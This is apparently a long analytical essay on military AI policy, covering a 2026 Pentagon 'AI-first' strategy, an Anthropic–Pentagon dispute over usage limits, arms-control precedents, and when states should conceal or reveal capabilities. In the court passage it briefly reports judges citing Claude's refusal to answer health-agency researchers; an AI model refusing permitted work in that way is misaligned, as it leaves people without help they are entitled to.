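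### The "AI-first" strategy

The premise that falling behind is the greater danger became American policy on 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader, monthly reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another gives three million staff access to commercial AI models.

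Hegseth also pressed the department to adopt AI quickly. It must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. If an exercise or experiment doesn't meaningfully include AI, budget analysts review it for "resourcing adjustment", which presumably means less money. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which Hegseth included obstacles in testing and evaluation among the barriers he was "blowing up".

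Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, not by whether the technology works. This is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asked for figures on how AI affects missions. But a unit can raise its usage figures in a week, while evidence that a program improves decisions in combat takes much longer to collect. Officers who need good numbers soon will probably concentrate on usage.

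The penalties are hard to reconcile with the argument that competition makes adoption inevitable. If competition alone made armies adopt AI, Hegseth wouldn't need to threaten the funding of an exercise that left it out. Flournoy could reply that a cautious bureaucracy needs pressure from its leaders before it responds to a real threat. That may be true, but adoption would then depend on a minister's decision to apply that pressure.

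Hegseth's main justification is that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfect AI. The side that favoured acceleration in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* argued similarly that inferior technology is the greatest risk, so an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later.

Even if competition makes adoption unavoidable, it doesn't determine how long an army should test. Suppose the first month of testing a targeting program prevents 8 units of harm, the second prevents another 4, and the third another 1.

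| Months of testing | Harm prevented | Net gain if each month of delay costs 3 | Net gain if each month of delay costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | −5 |

If each month of delay does 3 units of harm, the army should test for two months. If it does 6, three months of delay would do 18 units of harm, more than the 13 that all the testing could prevent. Hegseth's claim would then be correct, but one month of testing would still be better than none. The decision depends on whether another month of testing would prevent more harm than another month of delay would cause, and the answer differs between a chatbot that drafts reports and a program that recommends strikes.

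### Rivals or domestic interests

Some of the pressure to adopt comes from inside the state. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, argues that armed forces lack many of the incentives that make hospitals and companies cautious. A company that rushes out a bad product may lose customers or face lawsuits, whereas taxpayers bear the losses from a failed weapons project and civilians suffer from a targeting program's errors. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan sees paying for four competing products at once as a sign of how readily the Pentagon accepts losses, but it was also a sensible way to avoid depending on one supplier.

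Companies that would profit from adoption also advise on it. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) describes Project Meridian, a panel that Hegseth commissioned in September to recommend future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company xAI has one of the four contracts, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the drone maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups have sued for access to its meetings and records. The non-profit that runs the project says participants gain no advantage in procurement. The panel is too recent to explain the January strategy, but it could influence later strategy.

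One way to separate rivalry from domestic interests is to check whether the strategy responds to anything a rival has fielded. The public text names no rival state or system, only "adversaries" that it claims the United States already leads. Its classified annexes may be more specific. But two of the seven projects spread AI through the department's ordinary work, where a Chinese lead would matter least, and the order to remove suppliers' limits on use concerns American companies.

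Rivalry still explains the general direction. Flournoy made her case while Joe Biden was president, and Arbel and Tokson quote Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warning that a country behind China in AI would fall behind everywhere. People who disagree about most of domestic politics agree that China is the rival. But fear of China doesn't explain why the deadline for new models is 30 days rather than 90, or why an exercise without AI should risk losing its budget. Those details look like choices another defence secretary could have made differently.

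### Uses that states have given up

States have given up a usable weapon that their rivals could build, which contradicts the strong claim that competition makes adoption unavoidable. In October 1995 they agreed to ban the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The technology was ready, and a Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes from two or three kilometres away. The United States cancelled its own rifle-mounted laser that autumn. The protocol provides for no inspections, but no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon since.

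Armies gave up little under the ban. Bullets disable soldiers at least as well as blinding lasers do, and the protocol still allows lasers that guide bombs, measure distances or dazzle someone temporarily. The ban disproves the strong claim as a universal rule, but it is weaker evidence about weapons that armies would miss.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a harder test, because one of its main parties cheated. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. The convention then banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but had no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated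 meat. A defector described the programme to the British in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

The Soviet programme confirms that a state can't rely on a rival's unverified promise. But the United States did not restart its own offensive programme, even after it publicly raised suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980. It had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and its military had never found biological weapons very useful, since they act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side. Years of cheating apparently gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, although no war between the two tested this. A state that has another way to protect itself can therefore refuse a weapon without knowing whether its rival has done the same.

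The United States and China have also ruled out one use of AI. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by agreeing. The statement doesn't define its terms or provide for checks, and it doesn't exclude AI from warning systems, where a false alarm could mislead the human who decides. Still, it is a counterexample to the strong claim that the two main rivals can't agree to refuse a particular use.

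Autonomous weapons are harder to give up, because they already help armies overcome jamming and may have no good substitute. In November 2026 the members of the conventional weapons treaty discussed them in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin that year, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations. According to Reuters, as relayed by Khaama Press, about 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference agreed only to work on possible rules until 2028 and left open whether they would be binding. Advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia for the obstruction, according to an Associated Press article carried by WFTV.

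Any one of the treaty's 128 members can block a decision. If each independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all 128 would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time. The failure in Geneva is therefore weak evidence of what most states would be willing to refuse. But the states that opposed the rules include leading developers of these weapons, and a treaty without them would not reassure their rivals. The opposing states were also keeping an option open, which does not show that they had no choice about adopting the weapons.

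States that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 countries joined that treaty. In 2025, however, after years of restraint, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because the threat from Russia led their governments to think they might soon need the mines.

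### When a supplier refuses

A state that wants a particular use of AI usually needs a company to supply it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when a company refuses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

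Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth replied that no supplier should have a veto over the department. He did not necessarily plan to do what Anthropic had ruled out. WFMD quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was largely about who sets the limits. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that armed forces can't plan with confidence if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That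 concern is reasonable for a commander in the middle of an operation, but it is a weaker objection to these two limits, because the Pentagon knew them in advance and Anthropic could not enforce them by switching anything off.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label. Less than 24 hours later, Sullivan notes, the US military reportedly used Claude as it began its operations in Iran.

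Other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI signed an agreement that also set limits, according to Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post by one of its employees. The contract rules out domestic mass surveillance and using OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons, and the company keeps its own safeguards and engineers in place. The author admits that the limit on weapons required little sacrifice, because a large model running in a data centre was unlikely to fly a drone built to work without a radio link. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting for themselves, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

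A single company's refusal rarely stops a government, which needs only one willing supplier. If each of the four companies with 2025 contracts independently had an even chance of refusing a given use, all four would refuse only about 6 per cent of the time. A company can therefore reason, as governments do, that the work will go ahead with or without it. But losing a supplier can still hurt. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing that excluding Anthropic could weaken the United States in its competition with China. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber skills.

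The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic under one of them. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, and that Anthropic had no access to the model once the Pentagon deployed it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges required only a reasonable fear that Claude might fail in an operation, not evidence of bad intent. The judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a health agency, though Lin had noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*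 (2026) adds that the judges attributed the label to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public criticism.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he expected the court to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in an interview quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account.

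If the label stands, an American company can still refuse a military use, but it risks losing business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon. American procurement policy will then lead fewer companies to refuse, whatever China does.

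## Whether disclosure steadies or provokes rivals

A government that feels it has no choice about adopting military AI can still choose how much to reveal about it. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) describes this choice as a trade-off. A state that signals a secret capability in peacetime may gain politically, because its rivals become more cautious or stop trying to compete. But once rivals know about it, they can prepare for it, so it may be less useful in a war.

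### Weapons that work only in secret

A weapon can't deter a rival who has never heard of it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Green and Long illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth after a nuclear attack, but a rogue American general orders an attack before the Soviets announce it. Secrecy can even make war more likely. Kevin Lewis's *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation* (1989) warned the US Air Force that the better the United States hid its strengths, the more the Soviet Union might overrate its own chances. More recently, Rear Admiral Michael Bernacchi of US Space Command, who wants to deter attacks on satellites, complained that "the over-classification is killing us", according to SpaceNews.

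Suppose a rival attacks only if it thinks it has at least an even chance of winning. It puts its chances at 60 per cent, but a secret program that finds its missile launchers cuts the true figure to 40. The rival attacks, and the state that owns the program will probably win, but the rival wouldn't have attacked if it had known about the program. The argument for secrecy is that the rival might then have learned to hide its launchers. If it did, its chances would go back up to 60 per cent, it would attack anyway, and the state would have lost its advantage.

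This danger is greatest for a clandestine capability, which loses much of its effect once a rival knows of it. A new tank still works after the rival has seen it, but a program that exploits a flaw in the rival's missile software may stop working as soon as the rival fixes the flaw. A state could announce such a program without giving details, but the rival would probably suspect a bluff. A demonstration would be more convincing but might show the rival what to fix.

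Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to signal a secret capability if it can duplicate or replace that capability, and if it is unclear whether the adversary can counter it.

| | Rival could counter it quickly | Rival would struggle to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| State has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal |

CANOPY WING was an alleged American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, it could interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. That would have been a rare advantage in a war, but the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily if it had learned of them, so the United States kept the programme secret.

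Both conditions held in 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a civilian airliner, Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations that showed Moscow was lying about the attack. Such eavesdropping was useful but hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet air defence force, which was also likely to resist a major overhaul.

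### Peacetime and crisis

The effect of a disclosure also depends on its timing. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast interview, Long explained why he and Green concentrated on peacetime. In a major war, a state uses what it has. In a crisis, it might reveal a secret weapon to make its rival back down, but the rival can then fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. A state that reveals the weapon in peacetime can influence what its rival builds over many years.

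Lewis also doubted that disclosure would steady rivals in a crisis. He thought technical experts would understand the new weapon, but their warning might be distorted before it reached the leaders. The leaders would also have political reasons for the confrontation, which a change in the military balance might not affect.

Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, are more optimistic. They use a formal model of crisis bargaining, partly because states hide and exaggerate their strength, making the historical record unreliable. In their analysis, revealing a secret capability can be worthwhile if it substitutes for military action, reduces the risk in a contest of resolve or makes up for weakness on the battlefield. These results are compatible with Long's objection if the disclosing state can turn its temporary advantage into a lasting settlement. That is harder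 with software, because the rival may repair the exploited flaw before talks end.

### Hunting Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s these missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to patrol fairly close to the United States. The US Navy became very good at finding them. This gave Washington warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly get any other way, and a chance to destroy the submarines before they fired. American officials thought the Soviet Union could counter the tracking quite easily, for example by building quieter submarines, so they kept the tracking secret, as the two conditions predict.

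John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold the secret to the Soviet Union anyway, though the public learned nothing. Long says that the Soviet Union then changed its submarine programme radically, building missiles with a much longer range and keeping the submarines near its own coast, where other forces could protect them. The United States took years to recover some of its ability to track them.

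In the 1980s American admirals spoke much more openly about this recovered ability, including in testimony to Congress. Long explains that they had become confident the Soviet Union would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if it knew a good deal about American methods. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviet Union a "mountain" of American military and industrial strength that was too high to climb. Long considers this fairly effective.

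The case fits the theory's account of when the United States concealed its capabilities and when it revealed them, but it is weaker evidence that either policy worked. Soviet designers seem to have begun work on the longer-range missile in about 1964, before Walker started spying, so his betrayal can't explain the whole change. An analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) attributed the new submarines and patrol areas both to the success of Western submarine hunting and to changes in the American nuclear threat. A history of submarine warfare on the Federation of American Scientists website calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" for submarine hunters but labels the 1980s "Acoustic Parity". If Soviet submarines were by then nearly as quiet as American ones, the American advantage was smaller than the admirals implied.

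### When rivals copy what they see

Green and Long's conditions are about countermeasures, but a rival can also respond to a new capability by building its own. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange that includes a reply from Green and Long. A capability can meet both conditions and still be dangerous to reveal. Even if a state has plenty of substitutes for a program and its rival has no defence against it, the rival could build the same program and use it against the state or sell it to others.

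The Gulf War of 1991 is an example of such diffusion. The United States combined satellite navigation, surveillance and precision weapons to defeat one of the world's largest armies. NDU Press (2018) describes how governments around the world then tried to reproduce or counter these advantages. The United States could hardly have fought the war without revealing its capabilities, but a peacetime demonstration can also prompt rivals to copy or counter what they see. Rivals may not need technical details. For example, the release of OpenAI's o1 was enough for competitors to learn that its approach worked.

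How much disclosure helps a rival copy a military AI program depends on what the rival lacks. Proof that the program works could save years for a rival that has the data, chips and engineers and doubts only that the program is worth building. It helps much less if the rival lacks combat data or trained officers. Copying may also make both states safer, for example if each learns to shoot down the other's drones. The objection that rivals will copy is strongest for a program that favours whoever attacks first.

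### The bomber and missile gaps

Disclosure can also reassure a rival, because secrecy encourages worst-case estimates. The best-known examples of such estimates are the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in these weapons or soon would be.

| Soviet forces | American estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers in 1960 | As many as 800, by projections from the mid-1950s | Fewer than 200 |
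| Intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 | 50 to 100, by the national estimate of June 1961 | 4 |

In both cases the Soviet Union encouraged the error. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) describes how the Soviet air force made a small fleet of Bison bombers look much larger at the 1955 Aviation Day parade, reportedly by having the same aircraft circle round and pass again. American analysts couldn't visit the factories, so they based their projections on what they thought the factories could produce. By 1960 the United States had more than 500 B-52 bombers. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles worked in the same way. Secrecy wasn't the only cause of the false estimates, but without it nobody would have believed the boasts.

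After new satellite photographs arrived in the summer of 1961, American intelligence in September cut its estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. An honest Soviet disclosure could have corrected the estimate years earlier, and in Richardson's model correcting an overestimate lowers both sides' arms. But the Soviet Union would have had to admit that its forces were small while the United States had hundreds of bombers that could reach it, and a weak state has good reason to fear that such an admission will invite pressure.

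Later events suggest this fear was reasonable. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration let Khrushchev know that it knew the United States was ahead. A year later he was putting medium-range missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about his motives, but many think he wanted a quick way to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed. The disclosure may therefore have both corrected a dangerous belief in the United States and helped provoke the Cuban missile crisis.

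A false estimate of a rival's AI could last much longer than the missile gap did, because satellites can't photograph a targeting program. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share Scharre's concern that two states could go to war because each expects to win. Disclosure is therefore more valuable than it was for missiles, but also harder for a rival to check.

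### When disclosure confirms a fear

Sometimes a rival's worst-case estimate is correct. In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, wrote publicly that American forces would hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war, even before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Many observers thought this would alarm Moscow.

Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, reviewed 15 years of American testimony and official reports and found that officials had implied all along that they planned to attack Soviet missile submarines. Officials denied any such plan in some documents between 1980 and 1982, but he thought the denials were implausible given everything else they said. The United States was also buying equipment that couldn't tell a missile submarine from an ordinary attack submarine, so even a sincere promise to spare the missile submarines would have been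 hard to believe.

If Perse was right, the Soviet Union already expected the worst, so Watkins's frankness did little harm and the earlier denials did little good. Similarly, even an honest description of a military AI targeting program leaves a rival unsure of its purpose. Disclosure reassures a rival only when the system is less threatening than the rival feared.

Perse inferred Soviet beliefs from American statements and Soviet behaviour, so his conclusion is an informed guess. Even a rival that already expects an attack can react badly to a plan that makes it more vulnerable. Michael McDevitt, interviewed in CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*, recalls the objection that Soviet leaders who were losing their submarines might "use them rather than lose them". Supporters of the strategy expected the losses to persuade Moscow to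 end the war, but neither expectation was ever tested.

### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A state can disclose some facts about its forces and withhold others. In *Article Review 145*, a response to Green and Long, James Holmes (2020) distinguishes a capability from the equipment that provides it. For example, a navy can convince others that it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding how its missiles and sensors do it.

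Green and Long's example is stealth, techniques that make an aircraft hard to detect by radar. In August 1980 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States was developing it. The Air Force declared its first stealth fighter, the F-117, operational in 1983 but didn't show it to the public until 1988. Meanwhile, the United States allegedly fed Soviet spies misleading information about how stealth worked. In 1988 the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union knew enough about stealth to expect a real threat, but the agency had no evidence that the Soviets had a working counter.

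The decision to reveal was less strategic than this suggests. Mahnken notes that Brown made his announcement during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of his government for cancelling another bomber, and that it shocked the people who ran the programme. The United States also knew an unusual amount about how the Soviet Union could respond. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. In 1985 American intelligence predicted that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least ten years. Mahnken thinks the United States understands China and Russia today much less well than it understood the Soviet Union, so it would have more trouble judging whether they could counter a capability it revealed.

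A state should often be able to show what its AI can do without revealing how it works. Ukraine did roughly this when it published the distances and pass mark of its drone test but not the software. But AI is hard to show off, because a computer running an excellent targeting program looks like any other computer. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's remark that Soviet warships, with their missiles and guns on deck, looked more formidable than better American ships, which carried their missiles inside the hull. A state that wants its targeting program to deter anyone has to stage a test or use the program in combat, and both give a rival something to study.

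### Disclosure meant to mislead

Mahnken uses the term "selective disclosure" to mean revealing a capability to provoke a reaction from a rival, such as wasteful spending. He once worked on strategy at the Pentagon and thinks the United States should use this tactic more. His suggestions include advertising a technology that leads nowhere, showing off a system that will soon be obsolete so that the rival builds defences against it, and hinting at capabilities that don't exist.

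The Homing Overlay Experiment shows how such a deception can work. In 1983 and 1984 the US Army tested an interceptor meant to destroy a nuclear warhead in flight by colliding with it. The organisers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test the organisers removed the explosive but made the target easier for the interceptor's heat sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it. Officials presented this as proof that missile defence was within reach. One aim of the deception was to make the Soviet Union spend money on its own defences and on ways to defeat the American ones.

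Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but that doesn't show that the rigged test influenced them, since they already respected American technology and had heard Reagan's speeches. The Pentagon ended the deception partly because early failures had made the system look unreliable and partly because discovery would have damaged the American reputation for technological superiority.

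Mahnken's example of a dead end is the XB-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber. The Soviet Union wasted large sums on an interceptor and a missile to counter it and similar aircraft, and neither was much use against the low-flying bombers that the United States actually fielded. But the United States had seriously considered buying these high-flying aircraft, so the case is better evidence that rivals overreact to real programmes than that a government can plan such an overreaction.

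The trick also works only if the rival's countermeasures are useless. Suppose a state spends $10 million on a faked demonstration of a drone swarm, and its rival spends $500 million on interceptors. The rival has spent far more, but if the state later fields real drones, the interceptors can shoot them down. Mahnken himself warns that the tactic is less promising against China, whose economy is much larger than the Soviet Union's was and which can afford to respond to more false alarms.

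AI would suit this kind of deception because outsiders can't easily tell a working program from a rehearsed demonstration. Mahnken lists autonomy among the fields in which the United States might provoke rivals by disclosing progress. Companies may do the same unintentionally if foreign analysts treat their advertising as a forecast. An investor writes in War on the Rocks that defence start-ups advertise capabilities they only hope to build, because they need attention from government buyers.

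Manipulation makes every other kind of disclosure less credible. A rival that discovers one faked test has reason to doubt the next honest one, and Lewis warned that a state must avoid being "dismissed as an inveterate schemer". Manipulation also works by making a rival overestimate the state's forces, which in Richardson's model increases arms on both sides. A government can't expect to reassure a rival with some announcements while trying to frighten it into overspending with others.

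### Whether a decisive lead invites attack

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it could start a war. A state that learns it is about to fall permanently behind may prefer to fight now. Such an attack would be preventive, meant to stop a future shift in power, rather than pre-emptive, meant to strike before an enemy attack that seems imminent.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them, and a war would reduce the weaker state's payoff by 0.2. The weaker state has a 50 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. If its rival completes a new AI system, the weaker state's chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent, and it expects to have to settle for 0.2. The table shows how its choice depends on what it knows.

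| What the weaker state believes | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has a 30% chance of completing the system | 0.3 | 0.41 | Wait |
| The rival is certain to complete it | 0.3 | 0.2 | Attack |
| The rival has already deployed it | 0 | 0.2 | Wait |

The weaker state attacks if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to succeed. A believable announcement that a decisive system is on the way is therefore dangerous, while an announcement that the system is already in service deters, so states have reason to be more careful about revealing plans than deployments. The danger also disappears if war is destructive enough. If the loss from war is 0.4 instead of 0.2, fighting now is worth only 0.1, and the weaker state waits in every case. The losses from a war between nuclear powers could far exceed the value of anything they are likely to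 be disputing.

History gives some support to both sides. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Iraq had opened to international inspectors, and in 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria had kept secret, so neither openness nor secrecy prevented an attack. But in both cases Israel was stronger than its target, and the target had no nuclear weapons. The United States was open about its nuclear monopoly after 1945, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb instead of attacking.

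The fear is that AI could suddenly give one state the ability to destroy another's nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues mention worries that advanced AI might find submarines and mobile launchers or make a nearly perfect missile defence possible. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat these approaches even if the attacker had superintelligence. But they point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. States therefore have a good reason not to boast about a decisive advantage they don't have.

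The objection that disclosure could provoke rivals hardly applies to most current military AI. A rival won't start a war because an army has bought better software for recognising vehicles. It might start one if it believed that a program could disable its nuclear command system next month. Secrecy would not necessarily prevent this, because a leak or a rumour could lead the rival to the same belief.

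### Three test deployments

Green and Long's two conditions can apply to individual pieces of information as well as to whole systems. This matters for the target-recognition program TR-1, which performs worse in fog and relies on certain heat patterns that an enemy could imitate.

The army could tolerate some loss of performance from TR-1 because people watching the video can partly replace it. How quickly an enemy could counter TR-1 depends on what it knows. If the enemy learns only that TR-1 exists and marks vehicles in drone video, it can add camouflage and decoys, but it won't know which ones work. If it learns that TR-1 performs poorly in fog, it can move its tanks on the next foggy morning without spending anything. If it learns which heat patterns TR-1 looks for, it can put a cheap heater in a wooden frame and draw fire away from real tanks.

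The army can therefore defend publishing that TR-1 exists, what it does and that it can't fire. It can also publish how often the program wrongly marks civilian lorries, since an enemy would learn little from this about how to hide a tank. It should withhold the program's result in fog, the heat patterns and the model itself. Incidents are harder, because an honest report may reveal a weakness. An army could immediately publish what happened and who was harmed, then publish the technical cause once it has fixed the fault.

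A hypothetical cyber agent, a program that plans and carries out intrusions with little human help, depends on flaws in a rival's air defence software that the rival's engineers haven't found. Long points out that such a flaw may take only a few lines of code to fix. Even a vague announcement could make the agent less effective, because a rival that knows its air defences are the target knows where to look. The state using the agent might be able to reveal one flaw if it had 40 others that worked in different ways, but if it has only three, it should keep all of them secret.

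This secrecy prevents the agent from deterring rivals, because they don't know it exists. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already broken into its systems. The state that deployed the agent could reduce some of this danger by publishing rules on what the agent may not attack. Acton (2018) warns that cyber weapons and other non-nuclear weapons are increasingly entangled with the command and warning systems for nuclear forces, which raises the risk of nuclear use through miscalculation or accident. A rival that finds an intruder in such a system may think a nuclear attack is coming. A public promise to leave these systems alone wouldn't reveal any flaws the agent exploits, but the rival would have no easy way to check that the promise was being kept.

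A rule that a human must approve each strike is still useful if the enemy knows about it. Publishing the rule gives the enemy no flaw to fix and may reassure a rival that fears an accidental attack. It does reveal that cutting the link to the operator stops the strikes, but an enemy would try to jam that link anyway. Staffing numbers are more sensitive, because an enemy that knew only 20 people reviewed all the targets could send out more decoys than they could check.

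| Deployment | Defensible to publish | Better to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Target-recognition program | Existence, function, error rate on civilian vehicles, delayed incident reports | Results in fog, heat patterns, the model |
| Cyber agent | Rules on what it may not attack | Targets, performance, the flaws it uses |
| Human approval rule | The full rule and what counts as approval | Number of reviewers, time per decision |

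A state can make any of these choices without hiding its policy, and it has a good reason to hide a system's existence only for the cyber agent. Some military secrecy about AI goes beyond what these arguments justify.

### When a system can change overnight

Nearly all the evidence on concealment and disclosure concerns hardware. The Soviet Union needed about a decade to develop a new weapon system, so the United States could reveal something about stealth and expect its advantage to last for years. Software can change much faster, which is a reason for both secrecy and openness. A rival may be able to counter a program within days, but the state that reveals it may also be able to replace it within days. Mahnken argues that a state that can quickly take the next step in a competition can risk disclosing more.

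The effect of disclosure depends on which side adapts faster. Suppose a state reveals how a program works, its rival needs 30 days to counter each version, and the state then needs 10 days to field a version that defeats the counter. The program is effective for 30 days out of every 40, or three quarters of the time. If the rival needs only 3 days, the program is effective for 3 days out of every 13, or less than a quarter of the time.

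Updates also make old disclosures less risky. A test result for a version that the army retired last year may satisfy a legislator or a rival's analyst without helping anyone defeat the current version. But the army has to be sure that the current version doesn't have the same weakness. Researchers have found that inputs designed to fool one AI model often fool others too, and a new version of TR-1 trained on the same pictures might still mistake the wooden frame for a tank.

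Reassuring disclosures can become outdated just as quickly. If TR-1's drone already carries a weapon, the statement that TR-1 can't fire could become false after a single update. To keep its rivals reassured, the army would have to promise to announce such a change before making it, and the rivals would need a way to find out if it broke that promise.

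## Whether secrecy makes military AI worse at home

Secrecy also harms the state that practises it. An army that hides a targeting program from its rivals usually hides it from its own country's scientists, legislators and voters too, and some of them might have found the program's faults. Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, made this case in his 1989 essay "The Weapon of Openness". He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions" and expected open societies to end up with better military technology than closed ones.

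### Kantrowitz's argument

Kantrowitz thought the harms of secrecy were larger than its benefits but slower to appear. One harm is the loss of criticism. Suppose TR-1, the invented program that marks armoured vehicles in drone video, has a flaw that any one reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of noticing. If ten engineers inside the project review it, the chance that at least one notices the flaw is 40 per cent. Adding 40 outside reviewers raises the chance to 92 per cent, though one of them might work for the enemy. The real difference could be greater, because engineers who chose the training pictures together tend to miss the same things.

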